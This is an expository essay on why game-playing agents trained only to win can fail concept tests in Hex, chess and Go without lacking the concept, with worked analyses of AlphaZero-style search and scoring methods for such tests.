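# Reading low scores on concept tests of game-playing agents trained only to win

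## The agent, the concept test and what a failure can mean

A behavioural concept test measures whether a trained game-playing agent can use an idea that human players consider important. The tester picks positions in which the idea calls for a particular move, the expected move, and counts how often the agent plays it. The agent's pass rate is the share of positions in which it meets the tester's criterion. Researchers adopted the method from work on language models, where a good overall score can hide odd gaps in ability. The same concern applies to strong game-playing programs, because a win rate does not show which ideas a program relies on. However, a low pass rate is hard to interpret when the agent was rewarded only for winning, because it can play a different move and still win.

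Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, describe a case of this in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to build a chain of stones between two opposite edges. Their agent, playing Black against itself, had a chain with three gaps left. Each gap had two empty cells, either of which would close it, and White could fill only one before Black replied, so Black was certain to win. Six moves therefore brought the win nearer, but the agent sometimes played a seventh, which did nothing useful. When the researchers had the agent play the position out 100 times, it took more moves than it needed in 49 of them. They offered the position as an illustration and did not score it as a test. A test that counted only the six useful moves as correct would have recorded a failure each time the agent chose the seventh, even though Black was still certain to win.

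### Hex and three of its patterns

In Hex, Black and White take turns placing a stone on any empty cell of a rhombus-shaped board made of hexagons. Black owns the top and bottom edges, and White owns the left and right. The first player to join their two edges with an unbroken chain of stones wins. Stones never move or leave the board.

Hex has no draws, since the only way to block an opponent completely is to connect one's own edges. Having to move is never a disadvantage in Hex, because an extra stone is at worst useless to its owner, whereas a chess player can lose because every available move makes things worse. *Captured-Reversible Moves and Star Decomposition Domination in Hex* (Henderson and Hayward, 2013) lists the fact that having the move never hurts among Hex's basic properties, along with the fact that the first player wins on any square board under perfect play.

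The simplest pattern that new players learn is the bridge. In the diagram, ● is a black stone and the letters are empty cells.

```
   ●
  a b
   ●
```

The two stones do not touch, but each empty cell touches both of them. If White plays a, Black plays b, and if White plays b, Black plays a. Black has two ways to connect, and White can block only one of them in a single move. Seymour calls this a double threat in *Hex*, a strategy guide for players.

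A virtual connection is the general idea behind the bridge. It is any link that holds even if the opponent moves first and plays perfectly. Virtual connections also add up, so long as they do not need the same empty cells. Here is a simplified version of the position from the opening example:

```
 ---------   Black's edge
    a b
     ●
    c d
     ●
    e f
 ---------   Black's edge
```

The edge works like a row of black stones, so the pairs a–b and e–f are bridges too. Black needs one stone from each pair, three in all, and White cannot prevent this. Experienced players would resign as White here, but a program that plays every game to its end has to keep choosing moves.

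The third pattern is a cell to avoid, called a dead cell. An empty cell is dead if its colour can't affect who wins, however the rest of the board is filled. The cell marked x is dead whether the two cells marked with dots are empty or hold stones of either colour.

```
   ● ●
  ● x ·
   ● ·
```

The four black stones around x already form a chain, and a black stone on either dot would touch one of them, so playing at x gives Black no new link. White could use x only to connect the two dots, which already touch. Playing at x therefore amounts to passing, and Seymour advises never playing in empty dead cells.

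### The agent

DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Agents with the same design combine a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and returns a policy, **p**, which gives each move a probability, and a value estimate, *v*. In the Hex agent, *v* runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

The search, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), looks ahead from the current position. It repeatedly follows a line of play, preferring moves that have a high policy probability, have led to good values so far, or have had few visits. When it reaches a new position, it gets a value from the network and passes that value back up the line. After a fixed number of visits, it turns the results into a second set of move probabilities, **π**, and the agent picks its move from those. **π** is a corrected version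 of the policy, which is the agent's guess before it looks ahead.

Self-play supplies the training data. The agent plays whole games against itself, and each finished game yields a result *z*, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to make this quantity small:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the raw policy towards the search's move probabilities, so the network gradually absorbs what the search finds. The third keeps the weights small. The game's outcome enters only through *z*, which is the same for a win in 20 moves and a win in 40, so the agent gets no extra reward for winning sooner. A training signal that depends on the result, but not on the length of the game or the margin of victory, is a win-only objective.

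The agent that Lovering and colleagues studied came from earlier work by A. L. Jones on how playing strength grows with computing power. It had an eight-layer network, a search budget of 64 nodes and a 9×9 board. As Black it won 92 per cent of its games against MoHex, a specialised program that plays perfectly on boards up to that size. This is strong play, but Black can always win with perfect play, so the agent lost about one game in twelve that it could have won. Some of its failures on a concept test could therefore easily be real.

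### Recognising a pattern and using it

For Lovering and colleagues, a concept is a useful pattern of cells that carries over from one board to another. They write that understanding a concept "amounts to recognizing it and leveraging its implications during gameplay". Recognition and use have to be tested in different ways.

A probe tests whether the agent recognizes a pattern. The researcher feeds the network boards with and without the pattern and records the numbers that a given layer produces. A simple classifier, the probe, then learns to tell the two kinds of board apart from those numbers alone. If it does well on new boards, the layer carries information about the pattern. A probe can also pick up accidental regularities, so Lovering and colleagues trained a second one on boards whose cells they had shuffled in a fixed way, which keeps the same information but makes the patterns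 meaningless in Hex. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. Even high selectivity does not show that the agent ever acts on the information.

A behavioural concept test measures whether an agent uses a concept, by comparing its moves on a set of boards with the expected moves. For dead cells, the agent passes by avoiding them. The result shows only what the agent did on those boards. The paper's definition of understanding does not specify whether an agent must use a pattern at every opportunity or only when something depends on it. The two standards give nearly the same result for a human who likes to finish a won game, but they can give very different results for an agent trained only to win.

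### Three readings of a failure

If Black, to move in the earlier diagram with three bridges, plays elsewhere, the agent may have the concept and have chosen another winning route. Such routes provably exist in Hex. Henderson and Hayward point out that if a player would win even with the opponent to move, every legal move by that player wins. A chain of virtual connections from edge to edge puts a player in this position, so even a stone on a dead cell is an outcome-preserving move there, meaning that it leaves the result under perfect play unchanged.

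Some invented numbers show how little we can then learn from the test. Suppose 30 cells are empty, including the six in the diagram. One player knows all about bridges and has no preference among winning moves, so it picks any of the 30 with equal chance. Another has never noticed a bridge and plays at random. Each plays an expected move 6 times in 30, a pass rate of 20 per cent, so a failure is no evidence about which player made it. Their play differs only when White plays a. If b is now the one move that saves the game, the first player finds it every time and the second about once in 28, since one black and one white stone have been added. The real agent is neither of these players, but the example also shows that a position still being won after a stray move does not prove that the agent knows why it is won.

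The second reading, and the one most people choose, is that the agent lacks the concept. This may well be true even if the agent plays strongly. Lovering and colleagues cite earlier findings that ELF OpenGo, a reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, was exceptionally strong overall but had only partly mastered ladders, which are long forced chases across the board that human beginners learn early.

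The fault can also lie with the test, because answer keys are easier to get wrong than they look. In Hex, for example, Black captures a pair of empty cells if Black can answer a White stone in either cell by playing the other, leaving White's stone dead. Lovering and colleagues state that neither player should ever fill captured cells, but Seymour notes an exception. If one side has a settled win and the other will not concede, the winner may have to fill its own captured cells to complete the chain. Cells a and b in the three-bridge diagram are such a pair, because a stone on the second row captures the two cells between it and its edge. Black must play one of them to finish, so a key that always forbade filling captured cells would mark the agent down for ending the game.

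The test boards can also cause a failure. Lovering and colleagues assembled positions by program, which gives clean examples of each pattern, but they concede that such boards may never come up in self-play. A network may handle an unfamiliar arrangement badly for reasons unrelated to bridges. An agent that fails with a search budget of 64 nodes might also pass with a larger one, in which case the failure applies only to the agent at that setting.

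### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have dealt with this kind of problem for decades, using a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Writing for machine learning readers in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) defines competence as a system's underlying knowledge and performance as how the system behaves when prompted to express that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they expected nothing to happen, which looks like ignorance of gravity. But psychologists found that babies stared longer at objects floating without support than at objects resting on a surface. According to Firestone, the babies knew about gravity but had poor control of their hands.

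*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) distinguishes performance from competence, which makes it possible to discuss a Hex program's abilities without crediting it with knowledge. Performance is how closely behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Anything that prevents competence from showing in performance is called an auxiliary factor. Two of the paper's examples closely fit game-playing agents. An animal may fail the mirror test, in which it should notice a mark on its own body, because it has no motivation to remove the mark. Similarly, the Hex agent's training signal gives it no incentive to win quickly. In the other example, a language model first chose the wrong word to complete a sentence, then chose the right one when researchers let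 it run more internal steps on the same question. A small search budget can limit a game-playing agent in a similar way.

So a failed trial shows only that the agent did not play the expected move on that board. Concluding that it lacks competence also requires assuming that an agent with the concept would have played that move. This assumption is false in the three-bridge position. It is much more plausible where only one move wins, though it still depends on a correct answer key, a fair board and enough search.

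Human habits can slip into the premise unnoticed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors: reading human tendencies into a system's output too easily, and dismissing a capacity because it does not appear in a recognisably human way. Marking an agent down for dawdling in a won game looks like the second error.

But a determined defender can always think of one more obstacle to excuse a failure. Firestone's chimpanzee case suggests a way to guard against this, which is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but they may have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one with American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because he still failed without the suspected obstacle, the case for a missing competence became much stronger. The suspected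 obstacles in Hex are easier to remove. A tester can close off the other winning routes, correct the answer key, draw boards from real games or raise the search budget, and then run the test again.

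## What win-only training rewards and what it ignores

Lovering and colleagues, in their supplement, attribute the Hex agent's wasted moves to its loss, which does not reward speed. But the network also learns from the search, and a search could favour short wins even if the loss has no term for them. Their explanation therefore also has to take into account the rules of Hex and how the search picks moves.

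### The loss, term by term

The first term of the loss, (*z* − *v*)², ties the value estimate to the result. Suppose the agent wins a fraction *w* of the games that pass through some position. The average squared error is then smallest when

*v* = *w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × (−1) = 2*w* − 1

The value estimate is therefore a rescaled probability of winning. A position that the agent wins 99 per cent of the time should get 0.98, and one that it always wins should get 1, whether the wins take two moves or twenty. A long game supplies more training positions than a short one, but all the winner's positions have the same *z*.

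The second term, −**π**ᵀ log **p**, is smallest when the raw policy equals the search's probabilities. Its gradient with respect to the network's raw score for a move is *p* − π, so training raises a move's probability only if the search gave the move more weight than the network did. Game length can affect this term only if the search favours faster wins.

The third term, *c*‖θ‖², depends only on the network's weights.

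### Why every move can be a winning move

Henderson and Hayward showed that if a player would win even with the opponent to move, then every legal move wins for that player. This result has a short proof, based on a property that *The combinatorial game theory of Reverse Hex* (2026) calls strong monotonicity, which means that a player always does at least as well with their own stone in a cell as with the cell empty, and at least as well with the cell empty as with an enemy stone there.

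Suppose Black is to move but would win even if it were White's turn, perhaps because a chain of virtual connections joins Black's edges. Black then has a winning reply to anything White might do, and can play on any empty cell, *x*, however pointless, and still win. After playing there, Black follows the winning replies as if *x* were still empty. White can't interfere, because White can't play on *x*. If the replies ever call for a stone on *x*, Black already has one there, so Black plays on some other empty cell, *y*, and treats *y* as the empty one from then on. The real board is always the imagined board with at most one extra black stone. Black eventually connects on the imagined board, and an extra black stone can't break a black chain, so Black wins the real game too.

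The proof works only if Black has a move to spare. If White has just played into a bridge and would win by playing there again, Black must restore the connection. A test position is forced if only the expected move wins, and unforced if other moves win too. The three-bridge position is an extreme case of an unforced position because every legal move wins.

The proof also needs a game like Hex. *On the combinatorial value of Hex positions* (2021) develops a theory for the family of monotone games, in which every available move is good for the player who makes it. A tester should not assume that related games behave as neatly. Even in Rex+, a relative of Hex in which connecting one's own edges is bad, a stone of one's own can be better than an empty cell. *The Combinatorial Game Theory of Rex+* (2026) gives a position in which the extra stone wins the game for its owner because it takes away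 a cell that the opponent needed.

Delay is also unusually safe in Hex. Every move fills a cell and there are no draws, so a game on a 9×9 board ends within 81 moves, and a player who maintains a winning position will eventually win. In chess, a player who delays too long in a winning position can end up with a draw under the fifty-move rule.

### How the search handles a tie

In a position like this, every legal move has a true value of 1, so a search with accurate values faces a tie between all of them. What it does next depends on its rule for spending visits. Grill, Altché, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, give AlphaZero's rule in a simple form. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest score

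*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average value the search has found for the move so far, and *P* is the network's probability for the move, called the prior. The move has had *n* of the *N* total visits. The constant *c*, which is unrelated to the *c* in the loss, sets how much weight the prior gets. After the last visit, each move's share of the visits becomes its entry in **π**.

If *Q* is the same for every move, it has no effect on which score is highest. Neither does *c*√*N*, which all the moves share. That leaves *P*/(1 + *n*), so the search always visits the move that has had the fewest visits relative to its prior. With *k* legal moves, the ratios level out when

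1 + *n* ≈ *P*(*N* + *k*)

and for large *N* each move's share of the visits is close to its prior. The D'Hondt method divides parliamentary seats between parties by the same rule, with votes in place of priors.

The search therefore returns nearly the same probabilities as the network's own. The gap *p* − π is about zero, so training doesn't push the network towards or away from the faster win.

A small example shows how much the values must differ to change this. Suppose Black has two moves, the expected one with a prior of 0.3 and a slower one with a prior of 0.7. Let *c* = 1, give the search 64 visits, and hold both values fixed. If the values are equal, the formula gives the expected move 18.8 visits, or about 29 per cent. Counting the visits one at a time gives it 19.

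| Value of expected move | Value of slower move | Visits to expected move (of 64) | Share of visits | Pass rate if the agent plays the most-visited move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 30% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 21 | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | 62 | 97% | 100% |

A value of 0.98 means that the slower move wins 99 per cent of the time. The extra 1 per cent risk of losing shifts only two search visits away from it. When the slower move loses outright, the search abandons it almost completely, even though the network initially ranked it higher.

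The last column matters because agents with the same design can choose their moves in different ways. A contributor to *[ANN] Announcing AlphaZero.jl*, a forum thread about an open-source version of AlphaZero, explains that the network trains on the plain visit shares, while the agent chooses its move from those shares raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature setting. When the values are equal, the agent in the example plays the expected move 30 per cent of the time at τ = 1 and 15 per cent at τ = 0.5. As τ approaches zero, it always plays the most-visited move instead. A tester could therefore report that the same network with the same search plays the expected move 30 per cent of the time or never, depending on the temperature.

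Swapping the priors reverses the result. If the expected move had the prior of 0.7, it would get 45 of the 64 visits at equal values, and an agent that plays the most-visited move would pass every time. That agent would be just as indifferent to speed as the one that always failed. An indifferent agent's pass rate in an unforced position therefore need not be low, because it mostly reflects the network's priors, which may or may not match the tester's answer key.

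A larger search can eventually favor the better of two moves, even when their values are close, but it does not help with an exact tie. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, run the same rule on two slot machines that pay +1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and −1 otherwise. The search never stops visiting the worse machine, but that machine's share of the visits shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*. In the example with values of 1 and 0.98, the expected move would take the lead only after about 1,600 visits in total. Raising the search budget is therefore a good check on an agent that may not have looked far enough ahead, but it won't make an agent win sooner if it values fast and slow wins equally.

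### The search in the tested agent

The Hex agent used a modified search instead of plain visit shares. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes this search, which is based on work by Grill and colleagues. Their work addressed a weakness of visit counts. If the search finds a strong move late, most of its visits have already gone to other moves, so the strong move's share stays low. This matters most when visits are scarce. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, Grill and colleagues found that their correction helped greatly with 5 simulations per move, and that the standard version needed about 24 to reach a comparable level. Visits were also scarce for the Hex agent, which had 64 nodes for a board that can easily offer 60 legal moves.

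The correction replaces the visit shares with the distribution that they approximate. This is the one that gives the highest average *Q*, minus a penalty for departing from the prior. It has the form

π = λ*P* / (α − *Q*)

where λ is roughly *c*/√*N*, and α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Frankston and Howard explain it as the distribution that makes the search scores of all the moves equal, which is where the visit-by-visit rule was heading anyway. If every *Q* is the same, every move has the same denominator and π equals *P* exactly. The indifference argument therefore holds for the tested agent too, and in a cleaner form than for plain visit counts.

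But small differences in value have a larger effect in this agent. Jones found that the best setting for *c* was about 1/16, compared with 2 in earlier work, and the lower setting puts much less weight on the prior. With 64 visits and the same two priors, the formula still gives the expected move 30 per cent when the values are equal. When the expected move has a value of 1 and the other move 0.98, it gives the expected move about 76 per cent, compared with 33 per cent under the standard rule with *c* = 1. To get the larger share, the expected move needs a value 0.1 higher than the other move's when *c* is 1, but only about 0.006 higher when *c* is 1/16.

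These last figures come from the published formula and may not describe the agent exactly. Jones was unsure whether the low setting reflected some peculiarity of his system, but a known bug in how the released code calculates λ probably explains it. Still, a gap of one or two hundredths between the values might have been enough to break a tie, so anyone who excuses this agent's slow wins as ties should check how close the values were.

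### When shorter wins do score higher

Such gaps arise during training because an agent that still makes mistakes has more chances to spoil a long win than a short one. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of losing the game through a mistake on each further move. A win that needs one further move after this one is then worth 0.98, and a win that needs five is worth about 0.90. A move that wins at once has another small advantage. The search scores a finished game with its actual result, 1, but scores an unfinished one with the network's estimate, which is usually slightly below 1. So a win-only objective favours short wins, as long as they are also safer.

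Repeated training can turn a slight preference into a strong one. In each round, the network learns to copy the search's probabilities, which become the priors for the next search. For example, under the corrected formula with *c* = 1, if the expected move starts with a prior of 0.3 and the values stay at 1 and 0.98, its probability rises to 34 per cent after one round. It passes 50 per cent in the sixth round and 90 per cent in the twentieth.

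However, as the agent gets better at winning from the slower line, the estimate for that line climbs towards 1 and the pressure to choose the faster one fades. If the gap halves after every round, the expected move's probability levels off at about 37 per cent. How tidily an agent finishes its games therefore depends partly on how early it learned to hold its wins. If it was careless in won positions for a long time, it may have learned to finish quickly, and it could keep that habit after the pressure has gone. An agent that learned to hold its wins early would have been under less pressure to finish quickly.

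The obvious fix is a discount, which multiplies the value of a win by some factor for every move it takes. A typical factor, such as 0.99, has little effect at the end of a game, because a win in one move is worth 0.99 and a win in two is worth 0.9801, a difference of about 0.01. In the example with *c* = 1, this raises the expected move from 19 visits to 20. With Jones's published setting, it would raise the move's share from 30 per cent to about 60, but only if the network could estimate values to within a hundredth. A discount has much more effect over long stretches, since wins in 20 and 40 moves are worth about 0.82 and 0.67. The size of any reward for speed or margin therefore needs to be chosen with some care.

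The losing side is also indifferent among losing moves. Every loss counts as −1, so if the search finds that all of a player's moves lose, it again returns the prior. The loser gains nothing by holding out or by attacking the winner's weakest link. This affects any test in which the agent plays both sides. In the three-bridge position, White's most troublesome move is into one of the gaps, but Black's saving reply closes that gap and brings the win nearer. If White attacked one gap after another, Black would have to win in the minimum number of moves. Black can waste moves only when White leaves the gaps alone, so a long game in self-play reflects both players' indifference.

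### Two delayed wins in Hex

Lovering and colleagues built one endgame by hand to see whether the agent would take an immediate win. Black has 59 legal moves. One of them, B, completes the chain and ends the game. Another, A, forms a bridge that leaves Black two ways to win on the next turn, including B. They ran the agent's search 100 times, and in most runs it gave A a higher probability than B. B had a value of 1, and A's value was also high.

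The agent had not overlooked B, since it gave B a high probability too. It may have had a strong habit of making bridges, which is useful for most of a game of Hex. The search formula also allows a rough check on the explanation. With the published setting, B should rank first regardless of the priors once its value exceeds the others' by about 0.016. So either the two values were extremely close, or the prior influenced the agent more than the published setting implies, which the bug would allow.

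MoHex would choose B, but only because its programmers hard-coded it to complete the shortest connection. If MoHex passed a test of finishing promptly and the agent failed it, the difference would come from that rule and wouldn't be evidence of what either program had learned about bridges.

Lovering and colleagues write that every move in the three-bridge position had a value above 0.99, although their caption puts most of the values above 0.98. On either figure, the agent's estimated chance of winning was at least 99 per cent after almost any move, and the search scores differed little between the six useful moves and the wasted one. Black needed three good moves in a row to finish on time, so the agent did not necessarily waste its first move in all 49 of the 100 continuations that ran longer than necessary. An agent that made a useful move 80 per cent of the time, independently at each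 turn, would finish on time in about 51 games out of 100, but would pass a test of the first move alone in about 80.

These two positions, one of them built for the purpose, are too few to estimate how often the agent delays. They do show that it sometimes delays when it has already won, which is enough for the argument. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the same thing may have happened in the second game between AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators called AlphaGo's 167th move, in a game of 211 moves, "slack", and AlphaGo's objective also ignored the margin and the time taken. A single move that looked loose to human commentators can't establish much more than a possibility.

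### A hidden concept or a missing one

In the cases discussed so far, the agent had the concept but had no incentive to show it. The same lack of incentive could also have kept it from learning the concept.

The first term of the loss trains the network to represent whatever helps predict the result. The second trains it to represent whatever helps predict the search's choices, which differ from the network's own policy only when moves differ in value. If a pattern never affects the result of any game the agent plays, representing it does little to reduce either term, and any weights used to represent it slightly increase the third term, the weight penalty. The network might still represent the pattern by accident, or because it overlaps with something useful.

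How likely this is depends on how much the concept matters in the rest of the game. An agent that doesn't answer an attack on a bridge will lose close games because of it, so it has plenty of chances to learn the right reply before any game reaches a settled endgame. It would be surprising if a strong Hex agent had no grasp of bridges. At the other extreme, finishing a won game quickly never changes the result once the agent can hold its wins. Dead cells fall in between. Playing on one in a contested position gives the opponent a free move, which may lose the game, but in a settled position it doesn't affect the result. An agent could therefore learn to avoid dead cells when it matters and stay careless about them otherwise, or it could learn the idea only in part.

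Lovering and colleagues write that the agent is sometimes "either blind or agnostic to a winning move", which leaves both possibilities open. They suggest that its relatively poor results on dead cells may come from its indifference to wasted moves. They also see a risk for people who hope to learn from such programs, because an idea that is provably correct and useful to human players may have little effect on how a very strong agent plays.

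Self-play could make the problem worse. The agent learns only from games against itself, and once White has a lost position it has no particular incentive to attack Black's bridges. Black may then get little practice at defending them in the positions where a tester would most expect a confident answer, even though defending them would decide games against a stubborn opponent. We don't know whether this happened to the Hex agent, but the possibility means that indifference may not fully explain a low score. A tester can bring out a concept that the agent has but doesn't use by changing the position so that the result depends on it, whereas a concept the agent never learned would require a change in its training.

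## Checking whether the failed trials were still won

The simplest first step in interpreting a low pass rate is to check how the failed trials ended. If the agent still won nearly all of them, its unexpected moves probably did no harm, but if it lost nearly all, the expected move probably mattered. To find out, the tester scores each trial in three ways and lets the agent play every game to the end against a strong opponent.

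### Three scores for each trial

The expected-move score is the strictest, and many chess tests use it. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), a testbed for language models, uses multi-move puzzles and counts one as solved only if the model matches every move.

The outcome score accepts any move that preserves the outcome. To know which moves keep the win, the tester needs an exact solver or, failing that, a very strong engine; a short list of good moves is not enough. Liu and colleagues also scored single moves by whether they were among the three with the highest win rates according to the chess engine Stockfish. This is a reasonable measure of general quality, but it doesn't always match the outcome. If ten moves win, seven of them fail, and if only one wins, two moves that lose the win can still pass.

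The final-result score records whether the agent goes on to win. It can differ from the outcome score because an agent may keep a winning position with its first move and lose it later.

Here are some invented numbers for two agents. Each plays on from the same 100 winnable positions against a strong opponent.

| Invented example | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Played the expected move | 40 | 40 |
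| Played any outcome-preserving move | 98 | 44 |
| Won the game | 96 | 41 |
| Won after the expected move | 39 of 40 (98%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Won after another move | 57 of 60 (95%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |

Both agents passed 40 per cent of their trials. But Agent A kept the win in 58 of its 60 failures, so those failures are poor evidence that it lacks the concept, though they aren't evidence that it has the concept either. In the three-bridge position in Hex, even a player that moves at random gets a perfect outcome score. Winning the game is harder to do by luck, since the agent has to hold the win against good play, but it may do this without using the concept.

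Agent B gave up the win in 56 of its 60 failures. Indifference between winning moves can't explain those 56, but a shallow search or an unfamiliar board could.

Comparing win rates after passes and after failures can mislead because the two groups contain different positions. An agent might pass in the easy positions and fail in the hard ones, so the low win rate after failures would partly reflect the difficulty. A tester can control for this by returning to each failed position, playing the expected move for the agent, and letting it continue from there. If the agent now wins, the original move was the problem. If it still loses, it could not have won from that position, and the failure is little evidence about whether it learned the concept.

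The number of trials matters too. An agent that wins all 60 failed trials could still have a true loss rate of about 5 per cent after such moves.

### Why the opponent has to be strong

The final result is weak evidence that an agent kept its win if the opponent can't punish mistakes. Suppose Agent B meets an opponent that finds the refutation only one time in ten, and B wins whenever the opponent misses it. B then wins about 50 of the 56 games in which it gave up the win. With the 3 failed trials it won before, B's total is 53 out of 60, or 88 per cent, which makes it look much like A.

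Something like this may have happened in a benchmark for Chinese chess. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, had 12 language models play 119 winning endgames against a strong engine, Pikafish. Pikafish could not load two of the positions, so a simpler rule-based program played almost all of the defending moves there. When the models could see the board, they won 54 per cent of games from those two positions (39 of 72) and about 3 per cent from the other 117. The two positions may also have been easier, so the defender may not explain the whole gap. But in one of them the rule-based program lost 18 games by giving check over and over, which Chinese chess forbids. That count includes games in which the models could not see the board.

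ChessArena also shows how much the choice of opponent can affect results. Most of the language models Liu and colleagues rated did better than a player that moves at random, but none could beat Maia-1100, a program built to play like a human amateur. A win after a failed trial therefore means more against Maia than against the random player, where it means almost nothing.

An opponent that plays perfectly but chooses moves only by the final result may put up little resistance once it is losing, so the opponent also needs to hold out for as long as possible. Some chess databases make this easy because they record how many moves the losing side can last.

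For the same reason, the 100 self-play games that Lovering and colleagues ran from the three-bridge position are a weak test of whether Black could still have won if White had attacked the gaps. MoHex would be a better opponent, but a tester would need to make sure that it attacks the gaps when it is losing.

### Leela Chess Zero and the endgame tablebases

Endgame tablebases give the exact result under perfect play of chess positions with few pieces, along with the moves that preserve it. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them in *On the Road to Perfection?* to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on endgames with three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so Leela did not have to find the quickest win.

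For the ending of queen against rook, they tested 1,579,833 positions and found these numbers of mistakes:

| | Network alone | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 141,104 | 3,750 |
| Strong network | 4,011 | 46 |

With the strong network and a search, Leela made about one mistake in every 34,000 positions. The weak network had gone through only 60 updates from random play, but it still preserved the result in 91 per cent of the positions without a search. Because a barely trained network can score this high, a tester should always find out what a weak or random player scores on the same positions.

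The search cut the strong network's mistakes by a factor of almost 90, which makes sense for moves that differ in their true value. Some mistakes took much longer to correct. In one position, two king moves won, but both the network alone and the search chose a third that only drew, and Leela settled on a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations. In another, the network alone chose the winning pawn move, but the search switched to a drawing king move and returned to the pawn move only after about 2,700 simulations. A tester who stopped at 1,600 simulations, the largest budget in the main experiments, would have recorded real failures at that budget in both positions, although more simulations corrected them.

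Haque and colleagues left it to future work to measure how often Leela keeps a win but makes it longer. This matters because an agent could make no mistakes by their definition and still never win. It might keep choosing moves from which it could win, without getting closer to checkmate, until the fifty-move rule allowed a draw. A perfect outcome score on single moves in chess therefore needs to be checked against finished games.

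In a follow-up, *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller came closer to a concept test by looking at won positions in which Black had one pawn left. They chose these because human players seldom miss a chance to capture such a pawn and leave the king helpless. They still counted only moves that changed the result as mistakes. In the ending of queen and rook against pawn, Stockfish's network, without a search, made 87 per cent of its mistakes when White was attacking the pawn. White was also attacking the pawn in 57.5 per cent of the positions that the network handled correctly.

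Their counts imply an error rate of about 0.39 per cent when the pawn was under attack and 0.08 per cent when it was safe. The network was about five times as likely to go wrong in the positions that a human would find easier. This is a real weakness, but the network still kept the win in more than 99.6 per cent of those positions. A test that required the capture every time could have produced a very different pass rate, and it would have counted any harmless decisions to leave the pawn for later as failures along with these mistakes.

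### The best move and a good enough move in Go

Go endgames match Agent A even more closely. Late in a game of Go, the areas still in dispute often split into small regions that don't affect one another. In combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games that split up this way, each move has an incentive, which measures how much the move improves the position. If one incentive is greater than all the others, a move with that incentive is certain to be optimal, so the player doesn't need to look ahead. Other moves may lead to the same final result, but the player would have to look ahead to check.

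In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with an exact solver for such endgames. For positions with one dominant incentive, they recorded whether KataGo chose a move with that incentive and whether its move was optimal. "Play the move with the best incentive" is in effect a concept whose correct answers are reliably known, and an agent can fail to follow it without worsening its result.

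They averaged five runs with KataGo's strong network. Rounded to whole positions, the results were:

| Test set | Search | Best incentive | Other optimal move | Worse move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 positions from parts of one puzzle | None | 252 | 93 | 0 |
| | 100 visits | 255 | 90 | 0 |
| 125 positions from perfect games | None | 103 | 13 | 9 |
| | 100 visits | 106 | 16 | 3 |

On the first set, KataGo's network alone had a pass rate of 72.8 per cent for the best incentive, and none of its failures led to a worse result. On the second set its pass rate was higher, at 82.4 per cent, but about two in five of its failures led to a worse result. The same network can be harmlessly imprecise on one set and wrong on another, so a tester has to rescore each set separately.

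Adding a search also affected the two kinds of failure differently. It removed about two thirds of the moves that worsened the result in the perfect games, but hardly changed the number of harmless ones. We would expect this if the search could not distinguish between moves that led to the same result. The weak network fits this explanation less well, because the search also reduced its harmless failures, from about 139 to 99 on the first set. Perhaps a weaker player has more to gain from the biggest move, since it may make a mistake later.

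Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win and does not learn small differences between moves, but they acknowledge that their experiments weren't detailed enough to explain its trouble with incentives. KataGo also isn't trained purely to win, because its training includes predicting the final score.

KataGo then played matches against the solver, using the strong network and 500 visits per move. It kept the win in every match from the first set and in 90.8 per cent of those from the perfect games. On single moves from the perfect games, it had chosen an optimal move 98.3 per cent of the time with 100 visits. The lower figure for matches is compatible with this because errors add up over several moves. A player that keeps the win with 98.3 per cent of its moves will still have it after six moves only about 90 per cent of the time.

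Both networks failed on one position in the first collection at every search budget, but this did not affect the match results because the side to move was already losing. A score based on the final result can detect a mistake only if the agent could have achieved a better result.

Without a solver, it is risky to use the agent's own value estimate to decide whether a failure was harmless, as KataGo's hardest puzzles show. In one, only a single move won, and KataGo gave every candidate, including that one, less than a 40 per cent chance of winning, even with more than 200,000 visits. In another, it rated several losing moves highly and switched from a winning move to a losing one as the search grew. The values above 0.98 in the three-bridge position are safe to rely on only because a separate proof shows that every move wins.

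### When a failure was not a harmless detour

The Chinese chess results show the opposite pattern. The language models there had learned from far more than won and lost games, and they had instructions to force checkmate without delay, so they had little reason to win slowly. Chai and colleagues stored Pikafish's preferred first move for nearly every position as a reference, but they gave no credit for matching it and counted only wins as successes.

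In the trials where the models could see the board, they played the reference move first 26.1 per cent of the time, while a random legal move would have matched it 3.3 per cent of the time. They won 13.9 per cent of the trials that began with the reference move (155 of 1,117) and 0.8 per cent of those that began with another move.

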